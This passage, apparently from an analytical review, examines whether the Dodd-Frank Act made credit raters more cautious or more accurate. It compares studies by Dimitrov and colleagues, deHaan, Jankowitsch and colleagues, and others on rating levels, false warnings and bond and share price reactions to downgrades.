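To measure how informative rating changes were, Dimitrov and colleagues compared each bond's price on the last day it traded before a change with its price on the first day it traded after. They used only bonds that traded at least once in the five days on either side of the change. For shares, they took the return over the three days centred on the announcement and subtracted the stock market's return.

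| | Before the Act | After the Act | Is the difference statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonds, downgrades: average | −1.023% | −0.654% | Yes, at the 5% level |
| Bonds, downgrades: median | −0.251% | −0.246% | No |
| Shares, downgrades: average | −2.461% | −1.248% | Only at the 10% level |
| Shares, downgrades: median | −0.982% | −0.384% | Yes, at the 1% level |
| Bonds, upgrades: average | +0.300% | +0.344% | No |
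| Shares, upgrades: average | +0.062% | +0.369% | No |

Significance at the 10% level means that a difference this large would arise by chance up to one time in ten if nothing had changed. Economists usually use a threshold of one in twenty.

The average bond price fell about a third less on a downgrade than before the Act, but the median bond price fell as much as before. The average must have changed because the downgrades that had moved prices most became rarer or milder. The results for shares are more consistent, because the median reaction also shrank, by more than half.

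Downgrades also became smaller, averaging 1.41 steps per bond before the Act and 1.17 after it. If prices fall in proportion to the number of steps, the smaller downgrades alone would have reduced the average fall in bond prices from 1.023% to about 0.85%, nearly half of the actual change. For shares, the same calculation accounts for about a quarter of the change. Smaller downgrades might themselves be a sign of caution, but they do not show that investors had come to trust each step less.

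The financial crisis may have exaggerated bond prices' reactions to downgrades before the Act. Almost half of those downgrades took place in 2008 and 2009, when the bonds of weak companies were falling for many reasons. The study subtracts a benchmark from share returns but had no suitable one for bonds. It argues that a general movement in the market would have shown up in upgrades too. That is reasonable for changes in interest rates but less convincing for a panic, which would hit the bonds of weakening companies much harder than those of improving ones. By contrast, *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, by Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, finds that ratings became more informative after the Act, except for highly complex assets.

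### Why Fitch's market share might measure reputation

To find the industries where raters have the most valuable reputations to protect, Dimitrov and colleagues relied on *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011). Becker and Milbourn studied how Moody's and S&P responded when Fitch grew from a minor firm into a serious competitor. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. It grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare them.

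They treat reputation as an investment. A rater that refuses to inflate a borrower's rating annoys a paying customer now, but investors will still value its ratings in ten years, so borrowers will still pay for them. If a competitor is likely to take much of that future business, the rater gains less from being strict and is more tempted to inflate ratings. A rater with little competition therefore has more reason to be strict. Economic theory is divided on this, since a bad reputation may do little harm to a rater whose customers have nowhere else to go.

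Their results for 1995 to 2006 fit the argument. As Fitch's share of an industry rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings there, and the ratings tracked bond yields less closely. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. Speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was 13%, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was 31%. These ratios come from fewer than 200 defaults, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

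Becker and Milbourn found little sign that Fitch grew fastest where ratings were already high or default was hard to predict, either of which could have explained their results without competition. Fitch's share was unrelated to the growth of borrowing or profits in an industry, and accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong. Borrowers generally could not avoid a strict rating from Moody's or S&P, because both rated nearly every public corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn also used each industry's Fitch share in 1995 alone to predict its later share. The link between Fitch's share and higher ratings remained, although its size varied a good deal between versions of the test.

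### The results by industry

Dimitrov and colleagues ranked 11 industries by Fitch's share of ratings in the previous year and compared the lowest quarter with the rest. For this test they used only ratings from Moody's and S&P.

| | Lowest quarter by Fitch's share | Other industries |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative grade after the Act | 2.27 times as high | No significant change |
| Odds of a false warning after the Act | 8.21 times as high | 1.35 times as high |
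| Average fall in bond price on a downgrade | 0.402%, from 1.485% | 0.904%, from 0.869% |
| Average fall in share price on a downgrade | 0.914%, from 3.890% | 1.472%, from 2.138% |

An odds ratio of 8.21 would raise a bond's chance of receiving a false warning from 45% to about 87%, which is nearly double rather than eight times as high. The paper's estimate for an average bond is an increase of 42.3 percentage points, which is still very large.

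Nearly all the changes the study found occurred in these few industries. Elsewhere, rating levels did not change significantly, false warnings rose only slightly, and bond prices reacted to downgrades as much as before. This is the study's best evidence that something other than the general recovery contributed to the changes, because the recovery reached every industry. The concentration also means that the results for the whole sample do not describe a typical industry.

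The pattern is evidence about reputation only if Fitch's share is a good measure of it, and there are reasons to doubt that it is. By 2006 Fitch had a 28% share even in consumer durables, the industry where its share was lowest. That is close to the 31% that represented strong competition in the earlier study, although the two studies define industries differently. In the main study, however, Moody's and S&P still gave higher ratings after 2006 where Fitch's share was higher, so the link may hold at these levels too.

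Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's market share and rating levels once they allowed for unobserved features of industries that might affect both. But Hung, Kraft and colleagues (2019), in *Market Power and Credit Rating Standards*, studied 27 developed markets from 1994 to 2016 and found that ratings fell after the raters had gained market share. The trend reversed when a local rater won recognition from the SEC, which suggests that raters with more market power are stricter.

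One coefficient in the study by Dimitrov and colleagues also fits poorly with their interpretation. Before the Act, companies in the low-Fitch industries had better ratings than companies elsewhere with similar figures, and their odds of a speculative grade were about a third lower. If raters with little competition are stricter, these companies should have had worse ratings. The comparison is rough because this version of the model does not account for lasting differences between industries. But it suggests that the disciplining hypothesis could explain the fall in ratings, since they fell where they had been most generous. The hypothesis would still not easily explain the extra false warnings and the weaker reactions to downgrades.

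### Could the recovery explain the results?

The models compare actual ratings with those predicted from a company's figures, so raters will look harsh if they discount part of an improvement in those figures. As a rough calculation, multiplying the change in each variable's average by its weight in the model of rating levels predicts a fall in the risk score of about 0.65. Market value and idiosyncratic volatility, which both depend on share prices, account for about 0.51 of that fall. The Act's estimated effect is an increase in the score of 0.17, which would disappear if raters were right to disregard a third of the improvement in those two variables.

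Raters may have had good reason to disregard some of the information in share prices and volatility, which swing widely over a business cycle, because ratings are meant to be steadier. Becker and Milbourn suggest that raters deliberately avoid shifting the whole scale as default rates change. Such a rater would look lenient in a crash, when volatility soars and ratings lag behind, and strict in the recovery. Standards would then appear to tighten between a period that contains the crash and one that contains the recovery, even if the rater's policy had never changed.

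Krystyniak and Staneva (2024), in *The myth of tightening credit rating standards*, find this kind of problem in earlier research on whether raters had become stricter over several decades. Most of the apparent increase in strictness came from two variables, market value and idiosyncratic volatility. When they measured a company's risk relative to the average firm's, their model explained ratings better and showed little increase in strictness. Dimitrov and colleagues use both variables in the same way as the earlier research, though Krystyniak and Staneva did not test the effect of the Dodd-Frank Act.

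Dimitrov and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the economic cycle by also controlling for GDP, the level of the S&P 500 share index and its return over the past year, analysts' profit forecasts, and each company's own recent share return. Their results for rating levels and false warnings barely changed, which makes it unlikely that raters were simply responding to the state of the economy in some regular way. However, the sample covers only one crash and one recovery, so it provides very little evidence of how ratings normally behave over a cycle.

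They also considered whether share prices were already so low when the Act passed that bad news could not push them much lower. The S&P 500 averaged 1,225 before the Act and 1,297 after it, and valuations relative to earnings were similar. After controlling for both, they still found weaker share price reactions to downgrades in the low-Fitch industries.

The study's most revealing check repeated the analysis around the 2001 recession, before the Dodd-Frank Act. Ratings again became lower for companies with the same figures and false warnings again increased, so two of the study's main results also appeared without the Act. Unlike after the Act, the changes were unrelated to Fitch's market share, and share prices reacted to rating changes about as strongly as before.

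The comparison is imperfect because 2001 and 2002 also brought the Enron and WorldCom scandals and strong criticism of raters. *Rating Standards around the World*, by Attig, Driss and El Ghoul, cites Alp (2013), which attributes a tightening of standards around 2002 to this pressure. If so, the earlier episode is another case of raters becoming cautious under threat, and it is weak evidence of what a recession does by itself. But then it is puzzling that the caution of 2002 did not vary with Fitch's market share, if that share measures how much raters have to lose.

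### Start dates and the mix of companies

Congress debated the Act for a year before passing it. If the law caused the change, moving the start of the "after" period back into that year should weaken the results, because the period would then include months when the penalties were uncertain or had not been proposed. Dimitrov and colleagues tried three other dates. The table gives the odds ratios calculated from their whole-sample coefficients.

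| Start of the "after" period | Event | Speculative grade | False warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2009 | First House bill, with few provisions on raters | 1.02 | Under 1.2 |
| December 2009 | Bills containing the outline of the final provisions | 1.16 | 1.42 |
| July 2010 | The Act becomes law | 1.19 | 1.84 |
| May 2011 | The SEC proposes rules on raters' internal procedures | 1.14 | 2.19 |

As the authors expected, the estimates grow as the Act approaches, though neither estimate for July 2009 is statistically significant. The authors interpret the small changes after May 2011 as a sign that raters were responding to the threat of penalties and not to the SEC's proposed procedures. This interpretation is reasonable for rating levels, where the effect stops growing and is no longer significant. But false warnings kept rising, although no new penalty had arrived. Price reactions did not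 vary significantly with the starting date, probably because there were too few downgrades to detect a difference.

This check is some evidence against one rival explanation, the long trend towards lower ratings. Attig and colleagues estimate that standards for American companies tightened by about 1.5 steps between 2000 and 2016, and Dimitrov and colleagues do not account for such a trend in their models. At about a tenth of a step a year, the trend would lower ratings by about 0.3 of a step between the middle of their earlier period and the middle of the later one. But a steady trend would add about the same amount whichever date divided the sample, so it would not make the estimates grow from one dividing date to the next.

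The timing fits the Act, but the economic recovery could also explain it. Share prices began to rise in the spring of 2009, and if ratings lagged further behind them as the recovery went on, later dividing dates would also produce larger estimates.

Dimitrov and colleagues found that the companies in their sample had become financially stronger, although low interest rates after 2010 might have drawn riskier companies into the bond market. They got similar results when they repeated their tests using only companies rated in both periods. New borrowers therefore cannot explain the findings, though raters could still have known something about existing borrowers that did not show in the companies' accounts or share prices.

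### What has no comparison group

The Act applied to all the large raters and all their American corporate ratings from the same day. The study therefore had no comparison group of ratings that went through the same recovery without the new penalties. With no such group's change to subtract from the change in the ratings covered by the Act, the main estimates also include the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time and that the controls miss.

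One such change came in October 2010, when the fair-disclosure exemption ended. The exemption had let companies give raters private information (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating*, 2017). If companies then shared less, raters would have had less to tell investors, and downgrades would have moved prices less even if raters did not fear punishment. The effect may have been small, since according to Attig and colleagues, raters expected to keep their access to private information.

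The comparison between industries comes closest to supplying the missing group, because the law, the recovery and the disclosure rule reached all of them. If the penalties don't explain its results, something else must have affected the low-Fitch industries differently. That is possible, because the low-Fitch group was a quarter of 11 industries, or only two or three at a time, and the industries were re-ranked every year. Fitch's share was lowest in consumer durables in 2006 and in business equipment in 2012, so the group did not necessarily contain the same industries before and after the Act. The study's measure of precision allows for events that affect all of one company's bonds, but not for events that affect a whole industry, such as a collapse in car sales. With so few industries, one or two such events could produce a large difference between the groups.

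## Whether ratings became less accurate

Dimitrov and colleagues took the rise in false warnings as a sign that ratings had become less accurate. But almost every speculative-grade bond gets through the following year without defaulting, so their count of false warnings is very close to a count of speculative grades. deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, instead measured how well ratings ranked borrowers by risk and found that the ranking had improved, mostly before the Act.

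### What a count of false warnings measures

Suppose a rater gives 400 bonds a speculative grade. At the 3.7% default rate that S&P reported for 2023, about 15 of them default within a year and the other 385 are false warnings. If the rater had no skill and none of the 400 defaulted, all 400 would be false warnings, so skill can change the count by 15 at most. But if the rater also gives speculative grades to 50 more bonds that don't default, the count rises by 50.

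DeHaan's figures imply a default rate of only about 1% for American corporate bonds between July 2009 and 2013. At that rate, the best possible rater would have 396 false warnings among 400 speculative grades, and the worst would have 400.

So the rise in false warnings is largely the same finding as the fall in ratings, but Dimitrov and colleagues treat it as separate evidence that later events did not justify the lower ratings.

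Because the sample contains no missed defaults, the extra warnings may look more wasteful than they were. Every bond that defaulted within a year already had a speculative grade, both before and after the Act, so a lower threshold for giving that grade could not catch any more defaults within a year. It might still have helped investors over a longer period. If a rater downgraded a company to BB in 2011 and the company defaulted in 2014, the downgrade would count as a false warning.

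The authors admit that their definition is strict because defaults are so rare. Checks with a two-year period and a cut-off at B+ gave similar results but do not solve this problem. In S&P's figures, nearly 88% of companies rated B went three years without defaulting, so the stricter cut-off mostly tests whether raters gave more grades of B+ or lower. The B+ results do show that the change extended beyond borderline companies near BBB-.

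A better test would compare each rating with the borrower's risk at the time. Dimitrov and colleagues considered using distance to default, which measures how far a company's assets exceed its debts, relative to how much the value of those assets fluctuates. They decided against it because nobody knows the correct default probability for each grade. If speculative-grade companies looked safer by this measure after the Act, raters might have been giving more false warnings or matching grades to risks more accurately. Dimitrov and colleagues' count of false warnings has the same ambiguity.

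### Why the two odds ratios differ

A speculative grade and a false warning are nearly the same outcome, so most of the gap between their odds ratios, 1.19 and 1.84, must come from differences between the models.

One difference is that the model of rating levels estimates one effect shared by all boundaries on the scale. If raters became much stricter around the investment-grade line but hardly changed their standards for AA and A, the model would average the two changes, and 1.84 would be the more accurate estimate at the investment-grade line.

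The controls could also account for the gap. Unlike the model of rating levels, the false-warning model includes the previous year's return on 30-year Treasury bonds. That variable takes only about seven values in the sample, so it can easily hide or exaggerate a difference between two periods. In deHaan's models of false warnings, its weight ranges from −2.3 to +0.2, depending on the sample and the years he includes.

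Rerunning the false-warning model with a speculative grade as the outcome would show how much the controls matter. Without that test, the figure of 1.84 shows that raters gave speculative grades more readily under one choice of controls, but it shows very little about their accuracy.

### How well ratings ranked borrowers

deHaan studied ratings of nonfinancial companies by Moody's, S&P and Fitch in three periods: 2004 to June 2007, July 2007 to June 2009, and July 2009 to 2013. The middle period begins with the mass downgrades of mortgage securities and ends with the recession. His "post-crisis" period therefore starts a year before the Act. He reports that ratings still performed as well or better when he extended the crisis period to 21 July 2010.

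deHaan's main sample has 130,654 observations, one a year for each bond and rater, whether or not the rating changed. Dimitrov and colleagues used only rating announcements, but deHaan argues that leaving a rating unchanged is also a judgement, and that a rater could improve its record on announcements by not updating ratings it was unsure about. He also repeated many of his tests on 65,053 announcements.

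He measured discrimination with a graph called the cumulative accuracy profile, in which bonds are counted from the lowest rating to the highest. The horizontal axis shows the share of all bonds counted so far, and the vertical axis shows the share of all defaulters that are among those bonds.

Suppose two of ten bonds default. If they had the two lowest ratings, the curve reaches 50% after the first bond and 100% after the second, and the area under it is 0.90. If they had the second- and sixth-lowest ratings, the curve rises later and the area is 0.65. A random order would give 0.50 on average. When defaults are rare, this area is almost the same as the area under an ROC curve.

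A rater that lowers every rating by one step leaves the bonds in the same order, so caution alone cannot increase the area.

| | 2004 to June 2007 | July 2007 to June 2009 | July 2009 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the profile, all ratings | 0.782 | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Area under the profile, announcements | 0.900 | 0.948 | 0.961 |
| Missed defaults, as a share of defaults | 27.1% | 0% | 0% |
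| False warnings, as a share of survivors, all ratings | 41.5% | 38.1% | 33.7% |
| False warnings, as a share of survivors, announcements | 49.2% | 39.4% | 37.8% |
| Ratings that fell more than three steps in a year | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Ratings that rose and fell within a year | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Average rating one year before default | Between B and B+ | About CCC+ | About CCC+ |

Ratings ranked borrowers much better after mid-2007 than before. In the sample of all ratings, the entire improvement had happened by the crisis period, before Congress passed the Act. Among the announcements, the ranking improved slightly more after the crisis. The Act therefore cannot have caused most of the improvement, but there is no sign that it made the ranking worse.

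The size of the improvement depends on an early period that may have been unusually bad. That period contains 303 defaults, about 82 of which were rated investment grade a year earlier. deHaan counts each bond and each rater separately, so a few companies with many bonds could account for most of those 82. His tests of the areas do not allow for this, although his other tests do. The missed defaults probably involve ratings from 2004 and 2005, because Dimitrov and colleagues found none among announcements from January 2006 on.

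The profile also measures only how well ratings separate defaulters from survivors, and more than 99% of the bonds survived. If a rater swapped the grades of an A company and a BB company that both survived the year, the area would stay the same. Excessive caution could therefore have made ratings worse at distinguishing sound companies from one another without affecting deHaan's results.

Ratings were also more stable in the later years, according to his tests. The share that fell by more than three steps in a year dropped from 1.7% before the crisis to 0.3% after it, and stayed lower when he allowed for differences between companies and bonds. Ratings also varied less within a year. Some of this added stability must be due to the recovery, because companies suffer fewer sudden losses in a growing economy. Reversals, in which a rating rises and falls within a year, were rare throughout and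 changed little.

To test timeliness, deHaan looked at the ratings of companies that later defaulted. A year before default, their average rating was about two and a half steps lower during and after the crisis than before it. General caution cannot explain a difference that large, because ratings of comparable companies fell by only about 0.3 of a step. But once he controlled for company and bond characteristics, defaulters' ratings over their final year were lower than before the crisis only during it, and not afterward.

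He also measured the time between a defaulter's last speculative-grade rating and its default. The average, taken on a logarithmic scale, was about 16 days before the crisis, 92 days during it and 57 days after it. With controls, the increase from before the crisis to after it is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence that raters became more timely is therefore much stronger for the crisis than for the years after the Act.

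### Why false warnings fell in one study and rose in the other

In deHaan's models, the odds of a false warning were 26% lower after the crisis than before it. They were 35% lower for announcements, the closest match to the sample that Dimitrov and colleagues used.

Dimitrov and colleagues include the crisis in their "before" period, but this probably doesn't explain the conflict. In deHaan's announcements, the odds of a false warning were somewhat lower during the crisis than before it, though not significantly, and lower still afterwards. Combining the first two periods would therefore not show an increase in false warnings.

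A more likely reason is that the two studies use different controls. Dimitrov and colleagues control for share-price volatility, which fell so steeply that their model predicted much better ratings. deHaan leaves out measures based on share returns because the shares of companies heading for default often stop trading, so using those measures would remove many defaulters from his sample. He says that most of his results hold when he adds controls for volatility and the state of the economy, but some may not.

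deHaan counts the fall in false warnings as a sign of better accuracy, but it is no better as evidence than the rise in the other study. Both mostly reflect how many speculative grades the raters gave. It is more useful to ask how often a speculative grade preceded a default. If raters had moved many sound companies below the line, that share should have fallen. By a rough calculation from deHaan's figures, it was 1.1% before the crisis and 1.0% after it. Both periods were fairly calm, so this gives little sign that speculative grades had become less meaningful.

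deHaan's results on rating levels show how much the choice of controls matters. When he compared each company with itself and allowed for its finances, ratings were 0.30 of a step lower after the crisis than before it. They had already been 0.24 of a step lower during the crisis, so most of the fall came before the Act. The same data therefore produce lower ratings with one set of controls and fewer speculative grades with another. In the announcements sample, the fall after the crisis was smaller and not statistically significant.

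### Lenders relied less on ratings

deHaan argues that downgrades moved prices less, even if ratings had not become worse, because the raters' failures on mortgage securities damaged their reputation and made investors trust their corporate ratings less too. Both kinds of rating carry the same brands and use the same letters. At a 2008 hearing, Congressman Chris Shays said he could not imagine any investor trusting the raters.

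deHaan draws on a model by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, published in 2009 as *Rating the Raters*. In the model, raters slowly build a reputation, then profit from it while they let quality fall, and lose it suddenly when defaults expose them. Because customers cannot observe quality directly, the damage can last even after a rater's results have visibly improved. In Morris's model, a rater distorts its advice because it fears for its future reputation. Here, investors disregard even good advice because the rater has already lost its reputation. Downgrades would then move prices less even if raters graded companies exactly as before.

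deHaan looked at 4,022 loans made between 2004 and 2012, excluding the crisis, to companies that borrowed both before and after it. Lenders set the interest rate as a margin above a benchmark rate. Before the crisis, a one-step higher rating went with a margin about 11% smaller for the same company, after allowing for its finances and the terms of the loan. After the crisis, a one-step higher rating went with a margin only about 4% smaller.

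Part of that decline could come from measuring margins in percentages. If lenders added the same amount to every margin after the crisis, the percentage differences between borrowers would shrink even if lenders trusted ratings as much as before. But a uniform increase would also have weakened the link between margins and companies' accounts. deHaan found no weakening for the Altman z-score, a measure of bankruptcy risk based on accounting figures.

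He also studied clauses that change the interest rate on a loan when the borrower's condition changes. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) gives the example of a $2.25 billion credit facility that Disney took out in 2005. Disney would pay 0.115 percentage points above the benchmark if S&P rated it AA- or better, and 0.30 points if S&P rated it BBB- or worse. Other loans tie the rate to a financial ratio. Among 1,364 loans with at least one such clause, 64% used a rating. The share fell by about three percentage points after the crisis, a statistically significant but small drop.

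Two further tests support the idea that the raters' reputations were damaged, though the second is weaker. From July 2011, ratings regained about a fifth of their lost influence on loan margins. The Act was still in force, so the recovery is hard to explain if the Act had made ratings lastingly less informative. deHaan also compared Fitch with its larger rivals, because Fitch had played a smaller part in the mortgage failures and received much less criticism. As he predicted, the influence of Moody's and S&P ratings fell by more. But Fitch's ratings had little influence to begin with, and they lost a slightly larger share of it, about 78% compared with 66% in the simplest version of the test.

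A general loss of trust also doesn't fit all the price evidence. It should have weakened reactions to upgrades as well, but Dimitrov and colleagues found no such change. Upgrades usually move prices so little, however, that a decline would be hard to detect. A general loss of trust also doesn't explain why the reaction of bond prices to downgrades shrank so much in industries where Fitch had a small market share and not elsewhere. Moody's and S&P used the same names in every industry, so distrust of them should have weakened reactions in all of them. Much of the damage to their reputation also came in 2007 and 2008, which are in the "before" period of the main study.

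Damaged reputations can therefore explain why lenders used ratings less, and perhaps some of the decline in price reactions. Raters' caution after the Act could have contributed to the rest of that decline, but deHaan's loan data cannot separate the effects of reputation and caution because his later period includes both.

### Leniency towards paying clients

A rater that had become generally cautious should have been less willing to protect its clients from downgrades. Herpfer and Maturana tested this with loans whose interest rates depended only on ratings, so a downgrade could directly cost the borrower money. The median cost in their sample was $520,000 a year.

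They found that raters were slower to downgrade a company when the downgrade would cost it more. An increase of one standard deviation in that cost reduced the chance of a downgrade by about 0.67 percentage points per quarter, or roughly 25% of the average rate. The effect was stronger for more profitable clients. It also persisted when a fall in commodity prices had made borrowers' troubles obvious, so it is unlikely that raters were slow because companies hid bad news from them.

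This leniency stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016, even after the financial crisis, when raters might have begun to fear lawsuits, and after Moody's and S&P settled with the US government over their mortgage ratings.

Raters could still have become stricter on average. The study follows the same borrowers over time to measure how much the cost of a downgrade to the client deters raters, but it does not measure the general level of ratings. Raters might, for instance, have lowered every rating by half a step while remaining just as reluctant to make downgrades that were costly to clients. But the disciplining hypothesis predicts that raters would judge borrowers more carefully on their merits, and in this market they still let the cost to the client influence their decisions.

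### Standards had been tightening for decades

Ratings had become stricter long before 2010. *Have Rating Agencies Become More Conservative?* (Baghai, Servaes and Tamayo, 2014) found that a company with unchanged characteristics would have been rated about three steps lower in 2009 than in 1985, for example BBB+ instead of A+.

London Business School's *Have credit rating agencies become too lenient?* describes how researchers fitted a model to S&P's ratings from 1985 to 1996 and used it to predict ratings from 1997 to 2009. Companies received lower ratings than the model predicted, though the two should have roughly matched if S&P had kept its standards unchanged.

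Companies had not become riskier in a way that justified the stricter standards. According to CFA Institute (2014), default rates fell among both the weaker investment-grade companies and the stronger speculative-grade ones. Baghai and colleagues also found that the companies most affected borrowed less, held more cash and grew more slowly. But investors seem to have partly allowed for the stricter standards, since they charged these companies less to borrow than others with the same rating.

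Alp (2013), in *Structural Shifts in Credit Rating Standards*, found a less steady pattern. From 1985 to 2002, standards tightened for investment-grade companies but loosened for speculative-grade ones. From 2002 they tightened for both, and by 2007 the average company's rating had fallen by 1.5 steps. In an earlier version, *Essays on Forces Underlying 2008 Financial Crisis*, Alp (2010) attributes the change to the threat of regulation, public criticism and the raters' concern for their reputations.

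The period after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 suggests that raters can become both stricter and more accurate under pressure. Dimitrov and colleagues cite research by Cheng and Neamtiu (2009), who found that after the Act, raters downgraded companies sooner, became more accurate and changed their ratings less erratically. But the pressure at that time came mostly from public criticism and the prospect of new rules.

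The long trend makes it harder to attribute lower ratings to the Dodd-Frank Act. A fall of three steps over 24 years is about an eighth of a step a year. The midpoints of deHaan's first and last periods are about six years apart, so the trend alone would lower ratings by about three quarters of a step. He found a fall of 0.30 of a step. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it shows no sign that the tightening sped up after the crisis.

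Krystyniak and Staneva dispute that the trend exists and attribute most of the apparent tightening to how earlier models used market value and share-price volatility. Alp had concluded that volatility could explain part of the change before 2002 but not the later tightening, because volatility then fell while ratings kept falling.

Whichever side of the dispute is right, the main study's estimated odds ratio of 1.19 probably overstates the Act's effect on rating levels. Baghai and colleagues note that Blume, Lim and MacKinlay first reported the trend in 1998, for ratings from 1978 to 1995. Dimitrov and colleagues took their model of rating levels from that work. If the trend is real, it would have lowered ratings after 2010 without any new law. If it comes from a flaw in the model, the same flaw could have produced the apparent fall after the Act. But a steady trend would not explain why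 the estimates grew as the dividing date moved towards July 2010.

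## How investors and rated firms responded

Dimitrov and colleagues took the weaker price reactions to downgrades after the Act as a sign that investors were learning less from them. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2018) found the opposite for non-financial companies' bonds in *The Rules of the Rating Game*, an earlier version of their paper on complex assets. They separated the financial crisis from the calmer years before it, which Dimitrov and colleagues had combined, but the crisis explains less of the disagreement than they suggest.

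### Three periods instead of two

Jankowitsch and colleagues compared rating changes before the crisis (January 2003 to November 2007), during it (December 2007 to 21 July 2010) and after the Act (to May 2014). They treat the years before the crisis as the best comparison for the years after the Act, because the economy was similar but the law had changed.

The sample contains 4,432 downgrades and 2,162 upgrades by Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Raters made about 85,000 changes in those years, but the study excluded many because the bonds were very small or hardly traded. The sample includes banks and other financial companies, which the main study left out. For each bond, the study compares the average price over the five days before the rating change with the average over the day of the change and the five days after.

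| Average price change | Before the crisis | During the crisis | After the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downgrades, non-financial bonds | −0.70% | −1.31% | −1.10% |
| Downgrades, financial bonds | −0.45% | −1.39% | −0.24% |
| Upgrades, non-financial bonds | +0.30% | +0.47% | +0.45% |
| Upgrades, financial bonds | +0.19% | +0.69% | +0.80% |

When non-financial bonds were downgraded, their prices fell by 0.40 percentage points more after the Act than before the crisis. That is large compared with the cost of trading these bonds, about 0.7% of the price in the days before a downgrade. An investor who foresaw a downgrade and sold early would have roughly broken even before the crisis but saved about 0.4% after the Act.

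The averages suggest that the Act led raters to study non-financial companies more closely, which fits the disciplining hypothesis, but only made them more cautious about financial companies, which fits the conservatism hypothesis.

Jankowitsch and colleagues explain the difference with the model by Opp, Opp and Harris. In that model, a rater can pay to investigate a borrower, or save the money and hand out the high ratings that investors want for regulatory reasons. Penalties for inaccurate ratings, and the removal of ratings from federal rules, make it less profitable to hand out high ratings without investigating. This may be enough to make the rater investigate a company that is cheap to analyse. The same penalties may not be enough for a bank, which costs more to analyse because it can change its risks quickly with derivatives and because the government may rescue it.

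The estimates are less certain than the averages suggest. A company's bonds tend to fall together when a rater downgrades it. The sample has 298 downgrades of non-financial bonds after the Act, but Jankowitsch and colleagues averaged bonds of the same company that a rater downgraded on the same day, and their regression for the period has only 78 observations. After controls for market movements, trading costs, and bond and company features, the reaction was 0.48 points stronger than before the crisis. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.95, so the true increase could be very small.

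For financial bonds, the reaction to downgrades was 0.23 points weaker after the same controls, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that raters only became more cautious about banks therefore comes mainly from upgrades, and a gradual rise in prices may exaggerate the reactions to those. During the crisis, financial bonds rose by about 6% in the 90 days before an upgrade, with no strong reaction on the day itself. At that rate, prices would rise by about 0.37% between the middle of the "before" window and the middle of the "after" window even without any reaction to the upgrade. That is more than half of the 0.69% in the table, and a similar trend could account for some of the 0.80% after the Act.

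Jankowitsch and colleagues also argue that the contrast between the two groups rules out explanations that would affect all bonds equally, such as raters learning from their mistakes in the crisis. This argument has some merit, but banks are an awkward comparison group. Governments had just rescued many of them, and other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act changed how banks were regulated. Both could have led investors to care less about a bank's downgrade in 2012 than in 2005.

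### How much the choice of baseline explains

The 1.10% fall after the Act is larger than the fall in the calm years before the crisis but smaller than the fall during the crisis. Jankowitsch and colleagues therefore attribute the main study's result to its "before" period, which includes the whole crisis.

Their own figures show that this cannot be the full explanation. Combining their 635 downgrades of non-financial bonds before the crisis with the 321 during it gives an average fall of about 0.90%, which is still smaller than 1.10%. Crisis downgrades make up a larger share of the main study's "before" period, because it starts three years later. If that share were half, the average would be about 1.0%, and it would have to be about two thirds for the average to exceed 1.10%. Including the crisis therefore hides most of the increase but does not turn it into a decrease.

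The figure of 1.0% is close to the 1.02% that Dimitrov and colleagues found for the years before the Act. The two studies mainly disagree about what happened afterwards, when bonds fell by 0.65% in one and 1.10% in the other. There are several possible reasons:

- The main study stops in May 2012, two years earlier.
- It follows prices only to the first day a bond traded after the downgrade, so it misses any further fall over the following days.
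- Jankowitsch and colleagues kept only bonds that traded fairly often and in large amounts, whose prices may respond more fully to news.

Someone would have to apply both methods to the same downgrades to find out which of these matters most.

The typical bond-price reaction to a downgrade did not weaken in either study. In the main study, the median price fall hardly changed. In Jankowitsch and colleagues' study, a similar measure that a few extreme falls cannot distort grew from 0.46% before the crisis to 0.70% during it and 0.80% after the Act. The evidence that bond investors stopped reacting to downgrades of ordinary companies is therefore weak, even with the crisis as the baseline.

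Jankowitsch and colleagues also used a statistical test to find the date when price reactions changed most. Over the whole period, that was the collapse of Lehman Brothers in 2008. When they started the search in the crisis, it was July 2010 for financial bonds and April 2010 for non-financial ones. These dates support dividing the period around the time of the Act, but April was three months before it became law. Congress had published the outline of the penalties by then, so raters could have begun to respond, but the market could also have been returning to normal.

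### Earlier downgrades and later upgrades

Bond yields also show whether investors saw a rating change coming. Riskier bonds pay higher yields, so if a bond rated BBB pays as much as a typical BB+ bond, investors apparently think it deserves a rating two steps lower. For each bond whose rating changed, Jankowitsch and colleagues compared its yield between 90 and 30 days before the change with the average yield of bonds in each grade to work out what rating the yield implied.

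| | Implied rating before the crisis | Implied rating after the Act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-financial, before a downgrade | 0.61 steps worse than actual | 0.13 steps better | 0.74 steps |
| Financial, before a downgrade | 1.82 steps worse | 0.91 steps worse | 0.91 steps |
| Non-financial, before an upgrade | 0.46 steps better | 1.28 steps better | 0.82 steps |
| Financial, before an upgrade | 0.74 steps better | 1.53 steps better | 0.79 steps |

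Before the crisis, investors usually anticipated downgrades. After the Act, they no longer did so for non-financial companies, where the gap of 0.13 steps was too small to distinguish from zero. But they anticipated upgrades much more than before. Jankowitsch and colleagues conclude that raters became quicker to downgrade and more reluctant to upgrade, and suggest that the one-sided threat of lawsuits explains the reluctance.

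The four changes in the table are all in the same direction and about the same size, so they may have a single cause. If raters became about 0.8 steps harsher whenever they reviewed a rating, they would downgrade companies before investors saw a problem and wait longer to upgrade them, without judging risk any better. Both the earlier downgrades and the later upgrades would then be signs of caution.

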